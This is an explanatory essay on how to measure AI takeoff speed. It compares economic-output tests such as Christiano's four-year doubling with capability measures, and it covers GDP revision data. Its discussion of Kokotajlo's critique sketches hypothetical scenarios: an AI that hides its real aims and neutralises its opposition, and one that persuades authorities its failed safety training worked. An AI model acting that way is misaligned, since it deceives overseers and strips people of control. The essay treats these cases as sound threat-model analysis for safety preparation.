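# Economic output and AI capability as measures of takeoff speed

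## What takeoff speed means and how it is measured

*Takeoff* is the transition from AI with modest influence on the world to AI that transforms it, and *takeoff speed* is how quickly that transition happens. Takeoff speed differs from AI *timelines*, which concern how long it will be until advanced AI arrives. Someone who doesn't expect advanced AI until 2050 can still expect a fast takeoff. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, treats takeoff speed as a question of whether, once advanced AI arrives, capability and impact grow over years or explode within days or weeks.

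There is no agreement on what marks the start or end of a takeoff, so "slow" and "fast" have meant quite different things. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) calls a takeoff "slow" if it lasts decades or centuries, "moderate" if it lasts months or years, and "fast" if it lasts minutes to days. But Daniel Kokotajlo points out in a note for the research group AI Impacts that the criteria for whether a takeoff has happened are usually ambiguous.

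### The four-year-doubling test

In 2018, Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend), proposed a criterion for takeoff speed that uses statistics on world output, the inflation-adjusted value of all final goods and services the world produces in a year. Takeoff is slow, in the wording Kokotajlo quotes, if there is "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before output first doubles within a single year. Christiano added that an eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year one.

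The word "complete" matters because if output doubles within a single year, it also at least doubles over any four-year period containing that year, unless it shrinks in the other three. Without the requirement that the four years finish first, nearly every takeoff would count as slow.

Doubling times can be converted to the annual growth rates reported in the news. If output grows steadily and doubles in *T* years, annual growth is 2^(1/*T*) − 1.

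| Time for output to double | Steady annual growth | Multiple of the 2026 growth forecast |
|---|---|---|
| about 23 years | 3.1% | 1 |
| 8 years | 9% | about 3 |
| 4 years | 19% | about 6 |
| 2 years | 41% | about 13 |
| 1 year | 100% | about 32 |

The first row roughly matches current world growth. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) puts growth at 3.5% for 2025 and forecasts 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). At those rates output takes 20 to 23 years to double, far longer than even the eight-year doubling.

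The companion condition rules out some abrupt takeoffs that the main test counts as slow. Suppose an economy has long grown 3% a year, then grows 84% in one year and 100% in the next. Output slightly more than doubles over the four years ending with the 84% year, so this path is slow by the main test, even though growth was normal until the year before output doubled in a single year. The path fails the companion condition because no eight-year doubling came before the first two-year one. A path that passes both with room to spare would double output in eight years, then in four, then in two, then in one. The last doubling would start fourteen years after the first one started. Christiano's "slow" can therefore cover a few years to well over a decade, and much of that range would count as moderate in Bostrom's scheme.

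Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), which models how AI automation feeds into research and growth, restates the test as a ratio between successive doubling times. Davidson calls a ratio of 2 or less slow and a ratio of 4 or more fast. If doubling times ran 24 years, 8 years, 2 years and 1 year, the ratios would be 3, 4 and 2. His best guess was a couple of ratios of 3 or 4 during the transition, followed by ratios slightly below 2, though he put more than a 20% chance on a ratio above 8. He presents these forecasts as his own judgements.

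Past growth is weak evidence for a slow takeoff. The quickest doubling in Davidson's table of world output since 5000 BC took 15 years and ended in 1977, so even an eight-year doubling would be faster than any on record. All five doublings since 1913 had ratios below 2. Kokotajlo searched a different series for cases in which output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled in four times as many, and found two. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC with no earlier doubling in as few as 4,000 years, and it probably did something similar between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of farming. The figures for those millennia are sparse reconstructions. A fast takeoff by Christiano's test would therefore have almost no precedent, which would make it somewhat surprising but is not much reason to rule it out.

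### Why Christiano used output

Christiano thought economic growth was a good indicator of other large effects of AI, such as military advantage, though he did not think growth itself was the thing to worry about. Powerful AI would have many consequences, and much faster growth was one that people could measure.

Christiano argued that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI system, somebody will probably build one that is slightly worse. That system would be nearly as useful, so people would use it and it would also have a large effect on the economy. If the strongest systems could push growth to 100% a year, their predecessors might manage, say, 50%. Christiano expected the gap between the two to last years, not months or decades. The most powerful systems would therefore arrive in a world that weaker ones had already transformed. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*,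 an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains the argument in everyday terms. Whoever can build a remarkable thing today could probably have built a less remarkable version a little earlier, and that version would still have been fairly remarkable.

This leads to a use of "slow" that confuses newcomers. In Christiano's view, the disagreement is mainly about what happens *before* superhuman AI, so a slow takeoff is one in which AI changes the world sooner relative to that point. In his fast scenario, growth jumps from 3% a year to 3,000% without pausing at 30%. The Astral Codex Ten essay reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

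The inference depends on its middle step, that people will use the weaker systems widely enough and soon enough to change output. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Christiano's main opponent in the debate, rejects this step. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of their exchange, he expects world output to stay on trend until the world ends abruptly.

### From capability to published statistics

A capability measure, unlike an output measure, tracks what AI systems can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses them. Davidson distinguishes "impact takeoff speed" from "capabilities takeoff speed" and notes that either can be faster than the other. Regulation might hold back a very capable technology for decades, so that capability would rise quickly but impact slowly. Or organisations might adopt advanced systems with less delay than earlier ones, and then impact would rise faster than capability.

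Davidson's main capability metric is the time between when AI could readily automate a fifth of cognitive tasks and when it could readily automate all of them. A cognitive task is any work that a person could in principle do remotely, or that the human brain does within a physical job, such as a plumber's choice of repair plan. Davidson weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from doing the engineering and changing their workflows, and could finish both within a year if they made it a priority. Full automation of a task also requires enough computing power to replace every human worker who does it, but the metric doesn't require that any workers have actually been replaced.

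*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, another Astral Codex Ten essay, reports his prediction that this span will last about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. The essay's point is that gradual, continuous progress can still be fast. Three years is shorter than the single four-year doubling that Christiano's test requires. The estimate comes from a model, and Davidson admits that nobody can straightforwardly measure the quantity today. In practice, a capability measure is a score on a particular set of tasks.

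The two kinds of measure apply at different points in one chain of events. A company trains a system that can do something new. Its staff may then use the system, before or without any release to customers, which is called *internal deployment*. If the company releases the system, *diffusion* follows, which is the spread from first availability to wide and effective use. Producers make more goods and services with the system only after diffusion, and statistical agencies then collect and publish the figures.

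RAND, an American research organisation, uses a coarser division. Its *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three stages. *Capability existence* is when a system with a given capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it. *Operational deployment* is when widely used products or workflows incorporate the capability, but before it has broad effects on society. *Societal transformation onset* is when AI begins to affect productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics measurably and at a significant scale. The table roughly matches these stages to the longer chain.

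| Step | What happens | Where to look for it | RAND stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A system can do something new | Capability measures, first inside the company | Capability existence |
| Internal deployment | The company's staff put the system to work | The company's own records | Capability existence |
| Release | Customers or the public gain access | Capability measures from outside testers | Start of operational deployment |
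| Diffusion | Firms and people learn to use it well | Adoption surveys, AI companies' sales | Operational deployment |
| Output | Production rises | No direct view until agencies compile figures | Societal transformation |
| Published statistics | Agencies collect and release estimates | Output measures | Societal transformation, already under way |

The match is inexact in two ways. RAND has no separate stage for internal deployment, so a system could be doing much of a company's research while still in the first stage. The third stage also covers more than economic output. A wave of AI-enabled attacks on power grids would count as the onset of transformation because of its effect on national security, even if world output grew an ordinary 3% that year.

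AI spending can raise output regardless of what the systems can do. Building data centres and buying chips count as investment, which adds to output when the money is spent. Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026) attributes the small upward revision to the IMF's 2026 forecast largely to spending on AI infrastructure. Forecast growth for 2026 is still lower than growth in 2025 because war in the Middle East has raised energy prices. The headline figure for 2026 therefore reflects both AI investment and higher energy prices, and is a poor measure of how capable the systems are.

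How long the whole chain takes is disputed. Sarma and colleagues give the electrification of American factories as an example of a long delay, with productivity gains across the sector coming two to four decades after the first adoption. ChatGPT, by contrast, had 100 million users within two months of its launch, and software spreads over networks that already exist. Sarma and colleagues advise against assuming that the historical gaps will hold for AI.

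Distinguishing between stages also resolves some apparent factual disagreements. Computer scientists usually forecast capability, while economists usually forecast economic effects. A researcher who predicts artificial general intelligence (which RAND defines as systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 can both be right. Sarma and colleagues argue that labour and education policy can wait for economic effects, which leave more time to observe and adjust. They say safety and security measures should respond to capability, since a dangerous capability can matter before many people have it.

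### Speed and time to prepare

Takeoff speed matters for defence because people need time to prepare and need to know what danger they are preparing for. If AI improves gradually, the argument goes, the danger becomes obvious before it becomes extreme. Researchers can test systems slightly weaker than the dangerous ones and learn how they fail. Governments can be persuaded to act, and the owners of banks, hospitals and power grids can repair software flaws before attackers find them, a kind of preparation known as *hardening*. Gradual progress also gives competitors time to catch up, so that many comparable AI systems exist at once and, on one argument, hold each other in check. Davidson writes that, all else equal, a faster takeoff means less warning, fewer people paying attention, less time for safety research on the systems most like the dangerous ones, and a higher chance that one actor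 gains a decisive lead. The Astral Codex Ten essay cautions that a slow takeoff with many actors would be muddled and hard for anyone to steer.

All of those benefits depend on the time between one level of capability and the next, and on defenders knowing about the new capability during that time. The four-year-doubling test measures economic output, which new capabilities affect only later. Christiano's argument connects the two by assuming that weaker systems reach the economy well before stronger ones exist. Whether slow output growth guarantees defenders the time that people associate with a slow takeoff depends on how long a new capability takes to show up in output, and on how far capability has risen by then.

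## Choosing between output and capability as the yardstick

Christiano's test is useful to defenders only if world output speeds up before the harm is done. Kokotajlo thinks it probably won't. His *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) starts from the date he thinks matters most, the *point of no return*, when people lose most of their ability to reduce AI risk. That could be the day an AI system seizes power, but he expects it to come earlier, perhaps when the system finishes training, or years before that if weaker systems have already set events on a bad course. He also expects people to lose influence gradually, with no single identifiable day.

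### Two effects of one cause

If world economic growth speeds up in the next couple of decades, AI capability will be the cause, according to Kokotajlo, who considers space mining, fusion power and 3D printing and finds no other plausible cause. A point of no return brought on by AI would also be an effect of AI capability. But the capabilities that raise growth may differ from those that cause people to lose control, and the two sets may take different amounts of time to have their effects. Barring a coincidence, growth tracks the danger only if both sets arrive at about the same time and take about as long to have their effects. Kokotajlo puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects that.

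AI capabilities can affect the world in a different order from the one in which they arrive. Suppose that systems able to raise world growth exist in 2030 but take six years to spread, while systems able to cause a point of no return exist in 2033 and need one year to do so. People would then lose control in 2034, two years before growth picks up in 2036.

Kokotajlo gives several reasons why AI might become dangerous before it greatly raises world output. New capabilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. Automating much of the economy requires AI that costs less than human workers, but a single system costing a million dollars a day could be worth running as the power behind a political faction. Raising world output may also require new products, new factories and the defeat of established firms, and politics and war can move faster than that. A takeover may not require much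 either, since an AI system whose safety training had failed might only need to persuade the authorities that the training had worked. Causing destruction may also be easier than creating wealth. Kokotajlo thinks dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, while none could accelerate world growth.

The argument from separate causes seems right, but it doesn't establish whether growth accelerates before or after the point of no return. As Kokotajlo says himself, it is equally compatible with growth accelerating years before. The claim that danger comes first rests on the scenarios, which he offers as a brainstorm.

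Christiano has a reply to each half of the argument. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he doubts that a technology could be decisive for general problem-solving yet no help with the other things people use machine learning for. If he is right, the two sets of capabilities arrive at about the same time and only the delays can differ. As for the delays, Kokotajlo wrote in a later review of his own essay that Christiano still expected growth to accelerate first, because he thought AI products would have much shorter development cycles than earlier products. Firms could then deploy one generation in the months or years before a substantially better one existed. Kokotajlo found this helpful but did not change his mind. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether deployment takes longer than the next big improvement in capability.

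### Slow by one measure and fast by the other

Kokotajlo would drop output from the definition. He calls a takeoff slower the more it has of five features in the period leading up to the point of no return:

- Smaller AI failures come before catastrophic ones, and people can learn from them.
- The AI systems that matter are diverse, unlike a world of lightly adjusted copies of one model.
- Far more people than before are worried about AI risk.
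- Many projects share in AI progress.
- The world has already become strange, with new technologies changing the strategic situation quickly.

Kokotajlo accepts that his list of five features is too vague to settle a bet, but he prefers a vague definition of what matters to a precise definition of something else. He expects the features to correlate with Christiano's test, though not strongly, and sketches two scenarios in which they diverge.

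In one scenario, new technology takes years to spread widely enough to affect world output. Meanwhile, weaker AI systems earn a lot of money, small failures alarm the public, and many projects compete. An AI system that has hidden its real aims then neutralises its opposition, which takes much less time than changing the economy. When growth does rise, it jumps from 3% a year to 300%, with no period at around 30%. That jump makes the takeoff fast by Christiano's test, even though it is slow by Kokotajlo's list.

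In the other, a government and a leading technology company requisition the country's major computing centres and build a human-level system that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. The system is clever enough to neutralise its opposition, and people soon lose control. The economy hardly changes at first, because the system is expensive and limited by computing power and legal restrictions. World output then doubles over four years before it doubles in one. This takeoff is slow by Christiano's test, but the four-year doubling is no use as a warning because it happens after the point of no return.

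### Conquest before industrial growth

Kokotajlo's historical precedent is the European empires. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the world's oceans. Historians usually date the start of the Industrial Revolution to about 1760, and on his reading world growth picked up strongly only around 1850. Many of the conquered peoples had passed the point of no return well before then. Christiano has described slow takeoff as like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. At those speeds, the 150 years from 1700 to 1850 would take between 18 months and 15 years.

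The growth figures partly support the precedent. Davidson's table in the *Takeoff speeds report* uses David Roodman's estimates of world output, as Kokotajlo's graph does. The doubling that ended in 1500 took 539 years, and the one that ended in 1820 took 223. Average growth had therefore already more than doubled over the centuries of conquest, from roughly 0.13% a year to 0.31%. But it was still far too slow for anyone to notice, and the steep acceleration came later, with doublings that took 83 years and then 33. The early figures are also rough. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* describes a similar series, by the economist Bradford DeLong, as based on population estimates and crude guesses at output per person.

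The same table also supports Kokotajlo in a way he doesn't mention. Between 1100 and 1913, each doubling of world output took at least a third as long as the one before, so by Christiano's test growth never sped up abruptly. Yet this gradual growth did not protect the Aztecs, whom Cortés conquered in two years.

The analogy is weaker on causes. Ships and navigation gave Europeans their reach, and steam engines later gave them growth, whereas the same general-purpose AI systems might produce both. Kokotajlo warns against relying on the analogy and says he takes seriously an objection Christiano raised to it. The analogy is best read as evidence that the order Kokotajlo fears is possible.

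### A two-part economy

Smooth progress in AI can also fail Christiano's test because of arithmetic alone. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* makes this point by splitting the economy into output driven by AI and everything else. Suppose AI output starts at 0.1 and grows tenfold each year, while everything else starts at 100 and grows 3% a year.

| Year | AI output | Everything else | Total | Growth over the year |
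|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 100 | 100.1 | |
| 1 | 1 | 103 | 104 | 4% |
| 2 | 10 | 106 | 116 | 12% |
| 3 | 100 | 109 | 209 | 80% |
| 4 | 1,000 | 113 | 1,113 | 432% |

AI output grows at the same rate throughout, but total output barely grows until AI is a sizeable part of it, and then grows very quickly. Total output first doubles within twelve months between about year 2.1 and year 3.1. The takeoff counts as fast because total output rose only 26% in the four years before that period, and nearly half of that rise would have happened without AI.

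Slower AI growth leads to the opposite conclusion. The starting size of the AI part hardly matters, so the growth rate can be varied on its own.

| Yearly growth of AI output | AI output relative to everything else when the first one-year doubling begins | Rise in total output over the previous four years | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 194% | 213% | slow |
| 3-fold | 97% | 119% | slow |
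| 4-fold | 49% | 67% | fast |
| 10-fold | 12% | 26% | fast |

The boundary lies at about 3.2-fold growth a year. A reply to the essay, presumably by Christiano since its writer treats the test as his own, reaches nearly the same figure by simpler reasoning. If AI output triples each year, total output first doubles within one year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was close to zero, so the total had already roughly doubled over those four years.

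The reply puts the chance of a fast takeoff by this test at 40–50%, up from an earlier 30%, with nearly all of that probability close to the boundary. It gives some reasons to expect a slower takeoff than the simple sum implies. People and AI systems may produce more together than separately, which would bring economic gains forward, and factories and computers take time to build. The main reason to expect a faster takeoff is that AI companies may put most of their AI labour into improving AI, where it adds to capability long before it adds much to output. A takeoff just on the fast side of the boundary would be hard to tell from one just on the slow side, so the label alone is a poor guide to how long anyone had to prepare.

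### Before the one-year doubling starts or before it ends

The verdicts above assume that the four-year doubling must finish before the one-year doubling *starts*. Christiano's wording could also mean before the one-year doubling *ends*. On that reading the two-part economy passes, because its first four-year doubling finishes at about year 2.9, about two months before the one-year doubling ends.

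Under that second reading, every continuously growing economy passes the test. When the first one-year doubling ends, output is twice what it was a year earlier and, because the economy was already growing, more than twice what it was four years earlier. Output must therefore have reached double its level of four years before at some slightly earlier moment. Since every growing economy passes, the result gives no information about takeoff speed, and only the first reading is worth using.

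AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), Kokotajlo's search for past breaks in growth, uses the first reading. Besides the two prehistoric cases described earlier, Kokotajlo found one that narrowly fails to count as a fast takeoff. World output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but had not doubled in the 1,200 years before that. But output had shrunk between 1100 and 1300, and a 1,200-year period ending in 1200 does contain a doubling, so the case doesn't qualify. A slump can therefore change whether a period counts as a fast takeoff without any change in technology.

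The frequency of the data can also change the result. Suppose statisticians recorded the two-part economy only once a year. Its first one-year doubling would run from year 3 to year 4, because output rose only 80% the year before. Output more than doubled over the four years up to year 3, from 97 to 209, so the same economy now counts as slow. It would still fail Christiano's companion condition, since output rose only 28% in the eight years before its first two-year doubling. Anyone who applies the test to annual figures should therefore check both conditions.

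### When regulation holds output back

In the two-part economy, AI output reaches customers as soon as it exists. Yudkowsky argues that regulation will prevent this (Yudkowsky and Christiano). He says people can already design a vaccine in a day but need years to get permission to sell it, so an AI system that designed one in an hour would make little difference. He thinks the costs of aircraft and medical technology are also mainly regulatory, and that the law already stops people from building houses. On his account, only improvements large enough to get around the bureaucracy succeed in the economy. He thinks a company might have the technology for a true self-driving car and use it to end the world a few years before regulators would have approved the car.

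Christiano responded by listing things that AI could help people make more of, including factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. He said some jurisdictions might refuse to build them, but he thought it improbable that the whole world would. Yudkowsky replied that the developed countries had all rejected open borders without needing to coordinate. Christiano still thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe.

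Regulation is a good reason to expect slow effects in medicine and housing, but a poorer one for software or data centres. It can still cause trouble for defenders even if Yudkowsky's claim is too strong. A hospital may need approval before it uses an AI system to treat patients, but a criminal can use the same system to attack the hospital's computers without approval. Rules that delay useful applications more than harmful ones lengthen the time between AI becoming dangerous and that danger showing up in output, even if some country eventually lets every industry go ahead.

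### What measured output leaves out

Even when AI increases production, published figures may show little of the increase. Statisticians weight each good by its price, so a good that becomes nearly free gets almost no weight. In an example from John Wentworth's *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (2021), an economy makes 3 units of apples and 3 of brass, each priced at $1. A new technique then cuts the price of brass to 10 cents, and people make 15 units of it while apple production stays the same. Output triples when measured at the old prices, from $6 to $18, but grows by a factor of only 1.36 at the new prices, from $3.30 to $4.50.

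Wentworth concludes that measured growth mostly tracks the goods that technology has changed least. He once took the smoothness of past growth as evidence that AI progress would be smooth too, but came to think it was almost no evidence of that. After a huge jump in AI, statisticians would recalculate past output at the new prices, and the goods that had stayed expensive would dominate the growth curve.

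Commenters on *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* raised two good objections. The first is that many statistical agencies now use chain-weighting, which updates the prices every period and links the results. The US agency takes the geometric mean of the two growth factors, which gives about 2 in this example. The second is that a falling weight is often correct. The billionth transistor is used for something much less important than the thousandth, and a trillionfold fall in their price has not made anyone a trillion times better off.

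Chain-weighting reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell (2026), an economist at the research organisation Epoch AI, explains that growth in real consumption is the average growth of all goods, weighted by their shares of spending. A good that takes 20% of spending and grows 1% adds 0.2 percentage points to total growth. As people get enough of one good, they spend their money on newer and scarcer ones, and its weight in the average shrinks towards zero. Trammell constructs a model in which one good after another becomes free and unlimited while measured growth stays the same. Digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales*, for example, are already free and unlimited, and readers spend their money on new books.

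Trammell thinks full automation could send measured growth far above anything in history, or leave it below today's rate. His median guess is that it will peak at about ten times its current rate, or roughly 30% a year. At that peak, output would double in a little over two and a half years, so it would never double in a single year. That path would not count as a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, however quickly AI had advanced. Trammell's models show only what could happen, and he admits that he is better at finding such possibilities than at judging how likely they are.

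Output can also lag behind capability when the statistics are accurate. In Davidson's model in the *Takeoff speeds report*, an unlimited supply of AI thinking multiplies output by only about four if equipment and technology stay fixed, because thinking can't replace physical inputs such as the bricks in a house. The economists Jones and Tonetti likewise find that growth in their model accelerates remarkably slowly even after machines take over most tasks, since the tasks still left to people limit total output. In such cases, output figures would describe living standards fairly well but would be a poor guide to what the AI systems could do.

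### The case for output

Someone has to choose which tasks a capability measure covers, but measuring economic output doesn't require that choice. Christiano told Yudkowsky that being worth a lot of money was the only general way to judge whether a development was a big deal. Yudkowsky had no better scale to offer. Asked by Christiano whether people could measure the speed of AI progress, Yudkowsky said they obviously could not and wondered what would go on the vertical axis.

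Output is also harder to game. A company can train a model to do well on a published test, but it can't as easily persuade millions of customers to keep paying for something useless. A sustained rise in output means that people have made more things. Davidson expects growth to stay steady or slow down without advanced AI, so a large acceleration with no other obvious cause would be good evidence that AI was responsible.

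Output also has the advantage of a long historical record. Kokotajlo could not have searched for precedents using benchmark scores, which don't exist for most of history. Trammell criticises output as a measure, but accepts that countries with higher output are nearly always better places to live, and that the same is true of decades and centuries. He objects to using output to compare possible futures with different technologies.

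These are strong reasons to use output to judge whether AI has transformed the economy, but weaker reasons to use it as an early warning, because output figures can come too late even if they are hard to fake.

### Davidson's alternative

Davidson reports both kinds of measure but puts more weight on capability, partly because economic signs may appear long after dangerous capabilities do. His output measure is how long world economic growth takes to rise from 5% to 20% a year. Even 5% would be unusual, since growth last exceeded that rate in a single year in 2006 and as a five-year average in 1974. In the two-part economy above, the rise from 5% to 20% takes slightly less than a year.

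Davidson's main capability measure is the gap between AI that can readily take over a fifth of cognitive tasks and AI that can take over the rest as well. His summary for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy explains that he forecasts this gap by estimating how much more *effective compute* it takes to train the second kind of AI than the first. Effective compute combines the amount of computing power with the quality of the algorithms that use it. The resulting estimate of about three years, reported in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, is much closer to what defenders need to know because it doesn't depend on when customers adopt the systems, how regulators treat them or which prices statisticians use.

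The capability measure also has gaps, since Davidson leaves out the cost of running the AI. He calculated that enough computing power to match a human brain already cost about $10 an hour, so he expects AI to be cheaper than a person by the time it can do a given task. But he acknowledges that the first system able to do a valuable task might be very expensive. Few firms would find it profitable to use a system such as Kokotajlo's, which costs $10,000 an hour, so it would hardly count as *readily* automating anything, yet in Kokotajlo's scenario it takes control.

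Weighting tasks by 2020 pay suits a model of economic growth, but it also creates a difficulty for anyone concerned with defence. Finding flaws in other people's software accounted for a tiny share of the world's pay that year, and designing pathogens accounted for almost none. AI could become very good at both while the overall percentage hardly changed, and long before it reached 20%. Defenders who want early warning have to test for these dangerous capabilities directly.

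## When output data arrive and what they can detect

Output figures can reveal a large acceleration within months, but a small one may take years to confirm. If US growth jumped to 19% a year, the rate that doubles output in four years, official estimates would first show it about four months later. A rise from 2.5% to 3.5% could stay uncertain for more than two years, because revisions and ordinary fluctuations are at least as large as the change.

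### One quarter of American growth

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes gross domestic product (GDP), the national counterpart of world output. It estimates each quarter's GDP three times within about 90 days of the quarter's end, revises recent years every autumn, and does a comprehensive update roughly every five years. BEA (2026) explains that the most complete source data, such as tax records, can take months or years to arrive, and that waiting for them would make the estimates much less useful.

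For the first quarter of 2026, for example, BEA initially estimated growth at an annual rate of 2.0%, which is how much the economy would grow if that quarter's pace lasted a full year. BEA lowered the figure to 1.6% in May and raised it to 2.1% in June. The annual update raised it to 2.5%, according to BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026).

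| Release | Date | Growth in the first quarter of 2026 | Main new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance estimate | around the end of April 2026 | 2.0% | Early surveys, with projections to fill gaps |
| Second estimate | 28 May 2026 | 1.6% | Fuller surveys, including early returns from service firms |
| Third estimate | 25 June 2026 | 2.1% | The full survey of service firms |
| Annual update | 30 September 2026 | 2.5% | Annual business surveys, tax returns, government accounts |
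| Comprehensive update | about 2028 | not yet known | Five-yearly economic census, new definitions and methods |

The date in the last row assumes that BEA keeps to its five-year cycle of comprehensive updates. BEA (2023) scheduled the previous one for September 2023.

The survey of service firms matters for AI because AI subscriptions and cloud computing are services. BEA once could not use any of this survey until the third estimate. Since 2017 it has received a partial version in time for the second estimate, according to Fixler, de Francisco and Schaaf (2024), *Revisions to Gross Domestic Product, Gross Domestic Income, and Their Major Components*.

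Tax data take far longer to arrive. BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) lists business tax returns for 2023 among the new sources and states that even preliminary figures for 2024 would not be ready. The newest tax returns used in the September 2026 accounts are thus from the first full year after ChatGPT's launch. Even the final data may miss some of AI's benefits.

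### How large the revisions are

BEA calculates that its advance and third estimates of quarterly growth differed by an average of 0.52 percentage points, up or down, between 2000 and 2024. The average size of these revisions has more than halved since 2010–2014, partly because other agencies now deliver their data sooner.

Later updates revise the estimates further. Fixler and colleagues compared the advance estimates for 1999–2022 with the latest figures for the same quarters and found an average difference of 1.21 points, again ignoring direction. The upward and downward revisions cancelled out almost exactly, so the advance estimates were imprecise but not biased.

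Estimates of growth over a calendar year are revised less than quarterly ones, because errors in one quarter tend to offset errors in another and changes to seasonal adjustment drop out. Fixler and colleagues put the average revision to real annual growth at 0.37 percentage points, counting from the estimate BEA makes the following March. Their table gives a larger figure, 0.71, for estimates made after the first annual update, although they write that revisions shrink over time. Revisions to nominal growth do shrink, from 0.38 to 0.22, so 0.37 looks plausible, but it may be too low.

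BEA's *Comparisons of Revisions to Real GDP* (2023) finds that early GDP estimates get the direction of change right 95% of the time, but correctly place growth above, near or below its trend only about 78% of the time. They are much better at showing whether the economy is growing than whether it is growing unusually fast, which is what someone watching for the start of a takeoff needs to know.

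BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), published on 25 November, raised estimated growth for the third quarter of 2026 from 3.4% to 4.3%. Software led the upward revision to investment, mainly because the Bureau of Labor Statistics had revised its software prices, according to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026). Downward revisions can be just as large. BEA first estimated growth for the last quarter of 2025 at 1.4% and had cut that to 0.5% by its third estimate.

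BEA also measures the economy by adding up the incomes that people and firms earn from production, a total that should in principle equal GDP. In May 2026, the two methods gave growth of 0.9% and 1.6% for the same quarter.

### The 2025 government shutdown

The normal schedule depends on government staff being at work to collect the data. After the shutdown in the autumn of 2025, BEA (2025) cancelled the October advance estimate for the third quarter and published two estimates instead of three. The first came out on 23 December, 84 days after the quarter ended, when the usual wait is about 30. It put growth at 4.3%, so official figures showed a strong quarter nearly eight weeks later than usual. BEA published the next estimate, 4.4%, on 22 January in place of the one due on 19 December.

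The disruption carried over into the following quarter. BEA moved the advance estimate for the end of 2025 from 29 January to 20 February and the second estimate from 26 February to 13 March, according to its *Economic Release Schedule Update*. It also had to fill in October prices that the Bureau of Labor Statistics was missing. The delays had largely cleared by the spring, but a similar interruption during a takeoff would make the quickest official output figures unavailable for a couple of months.

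### Why world output is later and rougher

The IMF and the World Bank compile world output from the national accounts of nearly 200 countries, so delays and errors in those accounts affect the world figures. The IMF publishes its main figures in April and October and shorter updates in January and July. Its January figure for the year just ended is still partly a forecast, because many countries haven't yet reported their fourth-quarter output. The World Bank usually adds its first broad set of figures for a year to its database around the middle of the following year.

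Some poorer countries publish only annual accounts, or publish quarterly ones many months late, and international bodies fill the gaps with their own estimates. Much production in these countries happens in small unregistered businesses that statisticians seldom survey, so the errors can be very large. When Nigeria modernised its accounts in 2014, replacing a base year of 1990, its estimated output for 2013 rose by 89%.

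Calculating world growth also requires choosing how to weight each country. The World Bank's usual growth figure converts each country's output at market exchange rates, while the IMF's headline figure uses purchasing-power parities, which are conversion rates that adjust for price differences between countries. Purchasing-power parities give more weight to poorer countries, which have tended to grow faster, so the IMF's figure is usually higher, often by around half a percentage point. This difference in method alone produces a gap as large as a modest acceleration in growth.

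The weights would matter even more if a takeoff began in one country. The United States produces roughly a quarter of world output at market exchange rates and about 15% at purchasing-power parities. If American growth jumped to 19% while everyone else grew 3%, world growth would be about 7% at market exchange rates, or 5.4% at purchasing-power parities. Either figure would be remarkable, but well below the 19% or so needed to double world output in four years. The earliest sign in output data would therefore appear in the national accounts of the countries that lead in AI.

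### What an early estimate can detect

Whether an acceleration shows up in the data depends on how large it is compared with the error in early estimates and the ordinary variation in growth from quarter to quarter. That variation would remain even if the estimates were perfect.

The size of the revisions gives a rough measure of the error. Fixler and colleagues report a standard deviation of 1.56 points for revisions from the advance to the latest estimate. If growth has really risen from 2.5% to a new rate, and revisions follow a normal distribution centred on zero, we can calculate how often the advance estimate would be closer to the old rate than to the new one.

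Recent data provide a rough guide to ordinary variation. BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Updated Estimate), GDP by Industry* (2026) gives growth of 3.8% and 4.4% for the middle two quarters of 2025. Growth in the next four quarters was 0.5%, 2.5%, 2.2% and 4.3%. The standard deviation of these six figures is about 1.5 points. The last column of the table shows how many quarters must be averaged for the rise to be twice the standard error, a common minimum for ruling out chance.

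| New growth rate, up from 2.5% | Growth per quarter | Chance that the advance estimate is closer to 2.5% | Quarters needed to rule out ordinary variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 0.9% | 37% | 9 |
| 5% | 1.2% | 21% | 2 |
| 9% | 2.2% | 2% | 1 |
| 19% | 4.4% | practically none | 1 |

At 3.5% growth, the advance estimate would be only somewhat better than a coin toss at detecting the change, and the calculated wait is nine quarters. The true wait would probably be longer, because the calculation treats the old growth rate as known exactly and uses a small, unusually calm sample of six quarters without a recession. At 19%, growth would exceed the old rate by more than ten times the standard deviation of the revisions, so a single advance estimate would be enough to detect it.

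One quarter of extraordinary growth would not establish that AI caused it. American output grew at an annual rate of more than 30% in the third quarter of 2020, when businesses reopened after pandemic lockdowns. A rebound like this is easy to recognise because it follows a slump, but after any extraordinary quarter, people should check where the growth came from before they credit AI.

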